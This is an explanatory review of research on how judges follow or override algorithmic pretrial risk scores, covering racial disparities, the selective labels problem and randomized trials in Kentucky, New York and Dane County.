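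Albright also compares the judges' decisions with strict adherence, in which everyone the recommendation covered would receive lenient bail and nobody else would. Black defendants had higher scores on average, 6.4 against 5.3, mainly because more of them had missed court dates or had prior felony or violent convictions. Under strict adherence, they would therefore have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. Judges' departures from the recommendation widened that gap to 9.3 points, nearly three times as large. This comparison is weaker evidence than the triple difference because it uses only decisions made after the reform. If unrecorded facts made judges harsher towards some Black defendants, they would explain part of the extra 6 points.

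These race results come from an earlier draft. The April 2025 version omits them and uses race only as a control variable. In a December 2025 CV, Albright (2025) lists the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Nothing in the later version contradicts the race results, but the estimate at the cut-off shrank between the two versions, so the exact race figures deserve some caution.

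### Differences between judges and within them

The 8-point difference has two possible sources. A judge may follow the recommendation more readily for white defendants than for Black defendants. Or each judge may treat both groups alike, but the judges who respond least to the recommendation may see a larger share of the Black defendants than of the white defendants. An invented example with two judges shows how the second works.

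| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in lenient bail, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 900 | 100 | 20 points |
| Judge 2 | 300 | 300 | 5 points |

Three-quarters of the white defendants appear before Judge 1, so their average gain is 16.25 points. Three-quarters of the Black defendants appear before Judge 2, and their average gain is 8.75 points. The recommendation has helped white defendants 7.5 points more on average, although neither judge treats the two groups differently.

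Kentucky's population makes such a pattern possible. In over half of its 120 counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 percent. Judges work in particular counties, so the racial makeup of the defendants they see differs widely.

To separate the two sources, Albright gave each judge four baselines in the regression, one each for covered and high-risk cases before and after the reform. The regression then compares Black and white defendants only when they came before the same judge, in the same period and score band. In the invented example, the racial difference would fall to zero. In Kentucky it fell from 8.0 points to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Albright describes this as a 75 percent reduction, though the two coefficients imply 79 percent. With baselines for each county instead of each judge, the difference is 2.4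 points.

Albright then compared the responses of the 114 judges who made at least 50 decisions both before and after the reform. The average response to the recommendation was 15 points, and it was about 4.1 points smaller for each 10-point increase in the share of Black defendants in a judge's caseload. Most of the racial difference thus arose because judges with higher shares of Black defendants changed their decisions less, for white and Black defendants alike, so an auditor who examined one judge at a time could have missed most of it.

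Individual judges may still have treated the two groups differently. The confidence interval around the 1.7-point estimate runs from about 9 points in favour of white defendants to 5 points in favour of Black defendants, so the difference within judges could be as large as the original 8 points. A longer period before the reform would have made the estimate more precise.

Differences between judges may themselves be related to race. Albright cites a 2021 study by Feigenberg and Miller, which found that courts in racially mixed parts of the American South punish similar cases more severely than courts in more homogeneous parts. Kentucky's judges are elected, and those in mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to give them less protection from political criticism.

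For 94 of the judges, Albright could test other explanations, including the judge's race and experience, whether the judge had faced an opponent in 2010, how often defendants the judge released were rearrested, and the county's population and crime rates. None of these removed the link between the share of Black defendants and a weaker response, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether the county was rural. With so few judges, it is hard to separate the effect of a county's racial composition from the effect of its being urban.

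### Did judges read "moderate risk" differently by race?

A popular account of Kentucky attributes the problem to how individual judges read the risk score. The Intercept (2020) reported that a 2019 study found judges were more likely to override moderate scores and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who has studied the reform, told the outlet that "for white defendants, moderate risk was interpreted as low risk", while for Black defendants judges took it as a sign of higher risk. The 2019 study appears to be *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, an earlier paper by Albright, who now lists it among "resting" papers.

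A higher statewide override rate for Black defendants fits this account, but it fits the two-judge example equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs to test where their predictions differ. If judges read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race, the racial difference should persist among defendants who come before the same judge, but most of it disappears in that comparison. The difference should also be concentrated in the moderate band. In Albright's March 2024 estimates, however, the reform helped Black defendants less across the whole range of scores from 0 to 13, including the low band.

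Both findings are evidence against the popular account as the main explanation, but some judges may still have interpreted the label differently depending on the defendant's race. The comparison within judges combines low- and moderate-risk cases, so it would understate a difference confined to moderate-risk cases. Repeating the comparison for moderate-risk cases alone would test this more directly, but the result would be even less precise because there would be fewer cases.

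### How long the effect lasted

Stevenson's own study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a policy change and compares it with what happened afterwards. This method doesn't need a comparison group that the policy left alone, but without one it is more easily biased than difference-in-differences by other events at the time of the change.

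Stevenson found that release without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, according to The Intercept. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, as judges went back to their earlier habits. Albright's data end in June 2013, covering roughly the first two years, so they can't show whether the racial gap faded too. If the gap arose because judges in whiter counties had responded more, it may have narrowed as those judges reverted, but that would need testing.

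The effect also looks much smaller if the evaluator counts people who left jail instead of people who received lenient bail. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the pretrial release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100 percent. One reason for the small increase is that some defendants who received lenient bail would otherwise have paid to get out. The reform saved them money but did not change whether they were released.

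Stevenson's results on race support the explanation based on differences between courts. As Albright describes them, judges who saw more white defendants increased pretrial release more after the reform. Once Stevenson allowed each circuit court to follow its own path over time, no change in racial disparities remained. Stevenson and Albright used different methods and outcomes, but both studied the same reform in the same state, and judges in another state might behave differently.

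### Evidence from other courts

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines felony sentencing in Virginia. It found that judges responded to the risk scores, lengthening sentences where the predicted risk was high and shortening them where it was low. Albright reports that this study, like the one in Kentucky, found signs of greater leniency towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Judges' responses to the score also varied with the defendant's age.

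Differences by age and by race should be judged differently. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, and Stevenson told The Intercept that a court deciding on risk alone would lock up "all the teenagers and young adults" until they turned 30. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may believe that young people are less to blame for what they do, and a risk score does not measure blame. Race gives judges no comparable reason to depart from the advice.

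This matters when simulating strict adherence by replacing each actual sentence with the recommended one. Where the score counts youth as a risk factor, the simulation could show both a smaller racial gap and longer sentences for young people. It also assumes that everyone else would behave as before, but prosecutors and defence lawyers might strike different plea bargains if they knew that the judge had to follow the score.

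Sentencing guidelines also turn facts about a case into a recommended sentence, and the people who calculate it sometimes make mistakes. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whose work Albright summarises, compared cases in which a mistake had made the recommendation too high or too low. The mistaken recommendations changed the sentences that judges gave. Because an arithmetic mistake should have little to do with how serious a case is, facts missing from the records are unlikely to bias this comparison. With enough mistakes in each group, an evaluator could use the same design to measure selective adherence, by checking whether judges follow mistaken advice more closely for one group than for another.

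In immigration detention, an agency withdrew lenient advice rather than introducing it. Albright reports that Hausman (2024) found that release rates fell by 50 percent after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed recommendations to release people from its risk tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so Hausman's results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

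Davenport's working paper *Discriminatory Discretion* (2023) also examines the use of pretrial algorithms. According to Albright, it models how an algorithm can affect decisions by changing decision-makers' concern about their image. A judge with such concerns might respond differently to the same recommendation depending on how overriding it would look.

### Traps in court records

Court records rarely contain everything the judge knew. In eight sample calls that Albright listened to, Kentucky's pretrial officers described the incident to the judge in words from the police report. The data include the charges but not what the officer and judge discussed. Two people with the same charge and score may have done quite different things, but a simple comparison of override rates treats them as alike.

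Comparing periods helps only if the missing facts affected decisions equally in both. Suppose that before a reform, judges set money bail for most defendants regardless of the details. Afterwards, they release people by default and override the recommendation only when they hear of something alarming, such as a threat to a witness. If police reports for one group mention threats more often, a new gap between groups will appear even though the reports have not changed. A triple difference would correctly attribute that gap to the reform, but it could not show whether the judges' reasons were good or whether the police had described similar conduct differently.

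Laws that introduce algorithmic advice often change other things too. The roughly 150-page House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People accused of those offences would then no longer appear in the bail records, and the remaining cases would be more serious, which might hide some of the rise in leniency. Albright therefore removed the affected offences from both periods. This correction is sensible but imperfect, because officers could still arrest people for some of these offences.

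Combining courts can also hide selective adherence. In this invented example, both courts follow release advice 10 points less often for Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Advice followed | Black defendants | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | 100 | 80% | 300 | 70% |
| Court 2 | 300 | 50% | 100 | 40% |
| Both courts | 400 | 57.5% | 400 | 62.5% |

The combined figures make judges appear to favour Black defendants, because most of these defendants appear in the court that follows the advice more often. An evaluator should therefore report the gap both for the whole system and for each court or judge. Studying a single county avoids differences between counties, but judges within it may still respond differently to the same score. One such study, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018), used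 records from one large Texas county to study how a risk-score policy affected bond decisions, detention and reoffending before trial.

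## Judging overrides when the outcome is never seen

Court records show how often judges override advice for each group, but not whether the overrides were right. If a judge releases someone against the advice, the court later learns whether that person returned to court and whether they were arrested again. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are observed only for people who received one of the two decisions. Randomizing which judges see a score does not solve it, because the detained people's outcomes are still missing.

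In the bail records that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang study in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges released 3,142 defendants against the algorithm's advice and detained 3,784 against it. Of the defendants released against the advice, 29 percent missed a court date or were arrested again before trial, which the paper calls misconduct. The rate was 14 percent among defendants released in line with the advice. There is no misconduct rate for the 3,784 defendants detained against the advice, because they were not released.

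One shortcut is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. But the evaluator wants to know whether judges notice real warning signs that the score misses. If they do, the people they detain for those reasons are riskier than their scores suggest, and the assumption understates how well the judges decided. Another shortcut is to calculate the results twice, supposing first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct and then that all of them would have. With these records, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

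### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Some courts assign each case to whichever judge is on duty, which is close to random. Judges on the same shifts see similar defendants, but some release far more of them than others. An evaluator can use the lenient judges' cases to estimate the outcomes missing from the strict judges' cases.

For each judge and each group, the evaluator calculates the share of defendants released and the misconduct rate among those released. Plotting these figures shows how misconduct changes as judges release more people. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives the group's average misconduct potential, which is the misconduct rate that would follow if everyone went free. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) call a hypothetical judge who releases everyone "supremely lenient". No outcomes would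 be missing for this judge. Because defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, the same rate applies to every judge's defendants in that group.

Here is an invented court with three judges.

| | Group A: released | Group A: misconduct among released | Group B: released | Group B: misconduct among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70% | 14% | 60% | 17% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 16% | 70% | 19% |
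| Judge 3 | 90% | 18% | 80% | 21% |
| Extrapolated | 100% | 20% | 100% | 25% |

In both groups, the misconduct rate rises by 2 points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so the lines reach 20% for group A and 25% for group B when everyone is released. Suppose Judge 2 hears 1,000 cases from each group. In group A, about 200 defendants would commit misconduct if released. The judge released 800 people, of whom 128 did so, which leaves 72 among the 200 detained. The other 128 detained defendants would not have committed misconduct. The same subtraction for group B shows that 117 of the 300 detained defendants would have committed misconduct and 183 would not.

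The evaluator can now compare people who would have behaved alike. Let R be the judge's release rate for a group, M the misconduct rate among those released and μ the group's average misconduct potential. Then:

release rate among people who would behave = R·(1 − M) / (1 − μ)

release rate among people who would commit misconduct = R·M / μ

Judge 2 releases 84% of the well-behaved defendants in group A and 75.6% of those in group B. For defendants who would commit misconduct, the rates are 64% and 53.2%. Weighting the two differences by how common each kind of defendant is gives an average of 8.9 points, so almost all of the judge's 10-point gap is unwarranted disparity.

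To study harsher overrides, the evaluator repeats the extrapolation using only cases in which the algorithm recommended release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 13.8 percent of all defendants in these cases would commit misconduct if released. The rate among those whom judges did release was about 14 percent. If judges had been detaining the riskiest of these defendants, the estimate for the whole group should have been clearly higher than the rate among those released. The comparison is rough because judges detained only 12 percent of the group, so an error of one percentage point in the estimate for the whole group would change the implied rate for the detained by more than 8 points.

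### Assumptions that could fail

The method requires defendants to be assigned to judges almost at random. Angelova and colleagues checked that lenient and strict judges on the same shifts saw defendants with similar records, charges and demographics. This check cannot cover facts that nobody recorded. The method would fail across Kentucky's counties, because each judge there sees a different population.

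The estimate also depends on the shape of the line. No judge releases everyone, so extending the line to a 100 percent release rate always requires an assumption about that shape. If the most lenient judges are unusually good at spotting the few dangerous defendants, their misconduct rates will be low, and the line will underestimate misconduct at 100 percent. Differences in skill cause this problem only if skill changes systematically with leniency in a way the line doesn't capture. The risk is smaller where some judges already release nearly everyone. In the records that Angelova and her colleagues use, a straight line gives an average misconduct potential of 14.7 percent, and a more flexible curve gives 13.5 percent.

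Finally, the calculation treats misconduct potential as a fixed fact about the defendant. But judges also set conditions such as drug treatment or regular contact with a pretrial officer. If these conditions prevent misconduct, a judge who uses them well will seem good at predicting who is dangerous.

### Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk assessment. The sample is 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The figures here come from the September 2023 working paper, and the published abstract reports the same main result.

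Each judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases. Judges usually decided from this report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and 54 percent of detention recommendations.

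A judge may override advice because they want to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. To separate this preference from skill at predicting misconduct, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants, they rank all defendants by risk score and estimate, by extrapolation, that 13.0 percent of the lowest-risk 80 percent would commit misconduct if released. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and differs only in leniency would match this rate. A judge who releases 80 percent and sees misconduct of 16 percent would have done better by choosing at random, since the average rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent.

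On average, judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates, which suggests that the stricter judges were not detaining the most dangerous defendants. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9 to 14.7 percent, although the number of incidents would have risen because more people would have been free.

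The 90 percent figure is corrected for chance, because a judge with few cases can look better than the algorithm through luck. Without the correction, 76 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The correction depends on assumptions about how skill varies among judges, but a different correction gave 92 percent. Other ways of extrapolating gave figures between 87 and 98 percent.

The paper also estimates that 69 percent of judges did worse than random selection, but this result is less secure. The standard error is 14 points, and the estimate falls to 41 percent without the adjustment for differences between shifts and rises to 92 percent with the more flexible curve. A safer conclusion is that most judges' overrides made decisions less accurate.

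About one-third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and two-thirds had a larger one. The evidence that the top 10 percent also did better on fairness is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Judges with smaller racial gaps are more likely to be in the better group when Angelova and her colleagues sort judges into a better and a worse group, but the relationship disappears when they use each judge's estimated accuracy.

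### What distinguishes the better judges

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show which judges are in the top 10 percent. Angelova and colleagues therefore separated the 19 judges with the weakest evidence of underperformance from the other 43. At the same release rates, misconduct was 1.5 points lower for the 19 than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher for the 43. A judge's performance in the first half of their cases helped to predict performance in the second half, so luck does not fully explain these differences.

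The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, party, gender and a law degree did not predict which judges were in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but with 62 judges and several characteristics to test, one such result could be due to chance.

The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm left out. Among defendants with the same score and record, the weaker judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for the better judges, though such an address was not a strong sign of risk. The weaker judges also demanded money bail more often. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment, so some of their advantage may come from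 preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on race.

Judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. Some judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

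Across all judges, harsher overrides of release advice rose by 10.6 points for non-white defendants after the event and did not rise for white defendants. An event outside the case therefore set off selective adherence. The evidence is unusually clear because it compares the same judges' decisions before and after the event, and the mix of defendants did not change noticeably. Misconduct among released defendants did not fall measurably afterwards, so there is no sign that the additional defendants detained were dangerous. The effect had gone by the fourth shift, so an auditor who averaged override rates over a year could easily miss it.

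### A race-blind algorithm still favoured white defendants

The same extrapolation can test an algorithm's recommendations. Arnold and colleagues did this with 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict misconduct from the current charge and criminal record, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. They set the cut-off so the model recommended release for 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual release rate.

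The model recommended release 10.4 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some of this gap reflects a difference in risk, since the extrapolated average misconduct potential was 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. But a gap of 7.9 points remained between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. A simpler model, similar to a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

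Most of the 7.9 points comes from defendants who would have committed misconduct. The estimates imply that the model recommended release for about 65 percent of the white defendants in this group and 49 percent of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have behaved well, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who checked only whether the model treated well-behaved defendants equally might therefore have passed the model.

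Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain how a model that never uses race can produce such a gap. If past policing was biased, Black defendants may have more prior convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A model that adds risk for each conviction then gives them higher scores. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the total difference in scores is:

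Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Each Γ is the racial difference in one input among people with the same misconduct potential, and each β is that input's weight in the model. If Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and each conviction adds 4 points of predicted risk, this input alone raises their scores by 2 points relative to those white defendants. In the New York data, a conventional model's scores were 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

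The paper's remedy is to subtract the racial difference from each input before fitting the model. This removed the gap in scores. The new model was also more accurate, with 12 percent less squared error, because it corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. However, the adjustment has to use each defendant's race, which according to the paper could itself be illegal under American anti-discrimination law.

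These results mean that full adherence is not a neutral benchmark for measuring selective adherence. If New York's judges had followed the race-blind model in every case, adherence would have been even across groups, but the 7.9-point gap would have remained. Overriding the model's detention advice more often for Black defendants might have reduced that gap. Albright's comparison with strict adherence in Kentucky shows what judges' departures added to the racial gap, but not whether the gap in the advice was warranted. An evaluator should therefore estimate unwarranted disparity both for the algorithm-only rule and for the final decisions.

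Misconduct includes new arrests, so uneven policing could also have inflated the 43.6 percent figure and made some of the gap look warranted when it is not.

### A test for mistakes that no aim could justify

Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate assumes that the judge is trying to minimise misconduct. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan 2022; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024) examines what an evaluator can show with weaker assumptions. It proves that no decision can count as a mistake unless the evaluator assumes something about the judge's aims. A judge who detains low-risk defendants and releases high-risk ones might care more about keeping high-risk defendants out of jail. If the evaluator also assumes nothing about what detained defendants would have done, the judge could have had perfect private information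 about each of them.

The evaluator therefore has to state which characteristics may affect the judge's aims. For example, a judge may be more reluctant to jail young people, so the evaluator would list age. Other facts, such as past missed court dates, may matter only because they help to predict the outcome. Among defendants who share the listed characteristics, a judge who predicts well should not release people from one risk group while detaining clearly safer people from another.

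To apply the test, the evaluator needs an upper limit on how risky the detained people could have been. Suppose a lenient judge releases 98% of young defendants with low predicted risk, and 5% of all the defendants in this group are released and miss court. Releasing the other 2% as well could raise that 5% to at most 7%. A strict judge sees similar defendants but releases 80% of them, and 3% of the whole group are released and miss court. At most another 4% of the group would have missed court if released, so no more than one in five of the people detained would have done so.

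Now suppose the strict judge also releases half of the young defendants with high predicted risk, and 35% of those released miss court. By swapping some people between the two groups, the judge could detain the same number of young defendants with fewer missed court dates. Neither a preference about age nor private information can justify the original decisions. This calculation uses the lenient judge only to set a limit, so it does not require extrapolation.

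In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) ran the test on the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the city between 2008 and 2013. They found systematic mistakes about missed court dates for at least 20 percent of these judges when judges' aims could depend on the defendant's race and age, and for at least 32 percent when they could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. The true shares may be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes and still pass the test. The judges who failed treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were.

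The clearest violation was in cases with Black defendants for 75 percent of the judges who failed under one set of permitted aims and 93 percent under the other. This suggests the errors fell unevenly, but clarity depends partly on the number of cases, so a group with more cases can show clearer violations even if mistakes are equally common. All of these violations involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and every judge passed in the middle of the range.

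The test allows race to affect a judge's aims so that a failure shows a prediction mistake and cannot be explained by prejudice alone. As a result, a judge who predicts perfectly but requires a lower risk before releasing a Black defendant would pass. Arnold and his colleagues' measure of unwarranted disparity would detect this judge's bias. An evaluator has to run both tests to find both kinds of fault.

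### What if judges have other aims?

A judge may release a defendant so they can keep their job, even though they are likely to miss court, or detain another because the alleged crime was shocking. Counting these decisions as errors mistakes a disagreement about values for a failure of prediction. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who has written critically about algorithms, told Courthouse News that "an algorithm is the opposite of a conversation" and that the question of when to jail people is philosophical and political.

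By law, judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct and should release most defendants. A judge who pursues another aim may have good moral reasons, but still performs worse at the task set by law. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether other aims could explain their result. If judges cared only about violent crime, for instance, their overrides should look better on that measure, but 94 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The figure was 91 percent when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. If judges were favouring certain kinds of defendant, the result should weaken when defendants are compared only with others of the same kind. It did weaken in some groups, but at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group by race, age, education or charge.

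These checks cover only aims that relate to recorded facts. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example of what records omit. A single parent may be more likely to miss court because of childcare, and jailing that parent does more harm. A judge who knowingly accepts the higher risk to avoid that harm would look mistaken in the data. An unrecorded aim causes this problem only if it favors releasing people who are also higher risk, so it seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain some judges' failures.

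How an evaluator weighs each kind of error also affects whether tighter adherence would help. Rambachan estimated what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who made systematic mistakes. Replacing only their decisions about defendants with very low or very high predicted risk never made results worse, and could improve them by up to 20 percent. Replacing all their decisions could make results up to 25 percent worse, depending on how harmful the evaluator considers an unnecessary detention.

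Bail suits these methods unusually well because the law sets a narrow aim and the court can later observe whether released defendants met it. At sentencing, judges also weigh blame and punishment, so a judge who departs from the risk score has not necessarily made a prediction mistake.

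## Randomising which cases come with advice

A field trial removes the main doubt about before-and-after comparisons. If chance decides whether a judge sees the score, an alarming detail in a police report is as likely to appear in a case with advice as in one without. The difference between the release rates with and without advice therefore gives the effect of the advice. Calculating this difference separately for two groups shows how the advice changed the gap between them, without assuming that trends would have stayed parallel.

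Researchers have run such a trial in child protection and another on bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an interim analysis by Imai and four co-authors, the Dane County trial was the first to test how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' real decisions.

### The Dane County trial

A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not influence the numbers. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. If the case number was even, they printed the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them for the first hearing. If it was odd, they printed nothing. The judge always had a sworn police account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

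In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final report, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) add that the lawyers on both sides could see the printout. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving the printout to the whole courtroom, including any arguments the lawyers based on it.

Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim analysis covers the first year and includes only each person's first hearing, which leaves 1,891 cases. It follows three outcomes: missing a court date (29 percent of cases), a new crime (28 percent) and a new violent crime (6 percent).

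The judge granted a signature bond, which is release without a deposit, in 705 of the 943 cases without the report and 705 of the 948 cases with it. The average effect was a fall of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. But Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts for each kind of recommendation show that the judge did respond to the report.

| Recommendation | Signature bonds without report | Signature bonds with report | Change |
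|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | +3.4 points |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) | −8.3 points |
| All cases | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) | −0.4 points |

The judge moved towards the advice in both rows, and the two movements cancelled out. Opposite effects on two groups can cancel in the same way, so an evaluator who finds no average effect still has to check each group. The interim paper gives the counts needed to do this for gender and race.

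| Group | Signature bonds without report | Signature bonds with report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 155 of 196 (79.1%) | 171 of 204 (83.8%) | +4.7 points |
| Men | 550 of 747 (73.6%) | 534 of 744 (71.8%) | −1.9 points |
| White | 380 of 496 (76.6%) | 380 of 507 (75.0%) | −1.7 points |
| Non-white | 325 of 447 (72.7%) | 325 of 441 (73.7%) | +1.0 points |

The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 points to 12.0, while the gap between white and non-white people shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. Neither change is statistically significant. The 95 percent intervals calculated from these counts are -2 to 15 points for the change in the gender gap and -10 to 5 points for the change in the race gap.

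These intervals are wide because a change in the gap is the difference between the effects in two groups, each estimated from only part of the sample. With two groups of equal size, detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many cases as detecting an average effect of the same size. A trial large enough to show whether judges use a score may therefore be much too small to show whether they use it unevenly across groups.

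The trial could test selective adherence more precisely than court records can. The evaluator would split the first table by group and compare how much the report changed the judge's decisions in each row. The cases without a report show how often the judge would have agreed with the advice anyway, so the comparison can exclude that agreement.

### Did the judge change the right decisions?

Imai and co-authors approach this question using the types from principal fairness, which statisticians call principal strata. They assume that detention never causes an offence, which leaves three types: safe people, preventable cases (who would offend only if released) and dangerous people (who would offend either way). Each person's type is fixed before the hearing, so randomisation gives both halves of the trial the same mix of types, apart from chance differences. A useful report should make the judge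 stricter with preventable cases and more lenient with safe people. For dangerous people, the right change depends on how much harm detention does.

The trial can show the direction of the effect on each type, even though types are not observed. Under the assumption about detention, anyone who is released and commits no new crime must be safe. If there are more such people in the half with reports, the judge must have released more safe people there. In the interim counts, 52.4 percent of people without a report received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1 percent of people with one, a difference well within the range of chance.

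The size of the effect also depends on how common each type is. If the data contain everything relevant the judge knew, 67 percent of people were safe when it came to missing court, 20 percent would have missed court whatever the judge decided, and the remaining 13 percent were preventable cases. For violent crime, more than 90 percent were safe.

The report seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women of every type, so it did not help the judge tell safe women from risky ones. With men, the judge became somewhat harsher towards those who would commit a violent crime if released and hardly changed towards safe men, which is closer to what the tool's designers intended. The report therefore widened the gap in how the judge treated women and men of the same type, and for violent crime this change was statistically significant for everyone except safe people. The paper compared races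 only among men, because there were too few women, and found no significant change.

The gender result is suggestive at best. Only 109 people in the sample committed a new violent crime, and few of them were women. Most results held up when the analysis allowed for the possibility that the judge had used unrecorded facts that predict behaviour, but the estimates for women became very uncertain.

### Decisions changed, but outcomes did not

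The final report covers the whole trial and a two-year follow-up. It confirms that the advice moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the advice was available and 58 percent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Yet new crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the advice and 27 percent without it, and violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly.

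Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool was poor at sorting people by risk, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Similar tools elsewhere are not much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a common measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.64 means that a person who offends has a 64 percent chance of scoring higher than a person who does not, compared with 50 percent if the scores were random.

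The other explanation is that the bail decision itself had little effect on offending. The team estimates that it changed whether a person offended for only about 5 percent of people. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented few offences.

The county ended randomisation before these results were available. In a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the report for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, which meant there would be no new comparison cases. The summary of the final report appeared four years later.

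### The judge, the algorithm and the two together

In a framework published in *PNAS* in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an evaluator can calculate exactly how the advice changed the number of mistakes. This is possible even though randomisation cannot show what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

In each half of the trial, the people who would behave well if released divide into those the judge correctly released and those who wrongly received cash bail. The two halves have the same share of well-behaved people, apart from chance. So if correct releases rise by one point, wrongful bail must fall by one point:

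change in wrongful bail = −(change in correct releases)

In the interim counts for new crime, correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so wrongful bail fell by the same amount. Wrongful releases, meaning signature bonds followed by a new crime, fell from 22.4 percent of cases to 21.3 percent. In total, mistakes fell by 1.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated data and adjusted for the facts of each case, also found no significant change in accuracy for any of the three outcomes.

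The method gives the change in wrongful bail but not its level. A fall of 0.7 percentage points could be from 15 percent to 14.3 or from 5 percent to 4.3.

| Quantity | What the trial shows, apart from sampling error |
|---|---|
| Wrongful releases by the judge, with or without the report | Exact value |
| Wrongful bail by the judge, with or without the report | A range |
| Effect of the report on either kind of mistake | Exact value |
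| Difference in mistakes between the judge and the algorithm-only rule | A range |

The last row is a range because the algorithm never decided any cases alone. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they make the same mistakes, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In the half of cases without reports, the judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm would have set cash bail, and the court knows how they behaved. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

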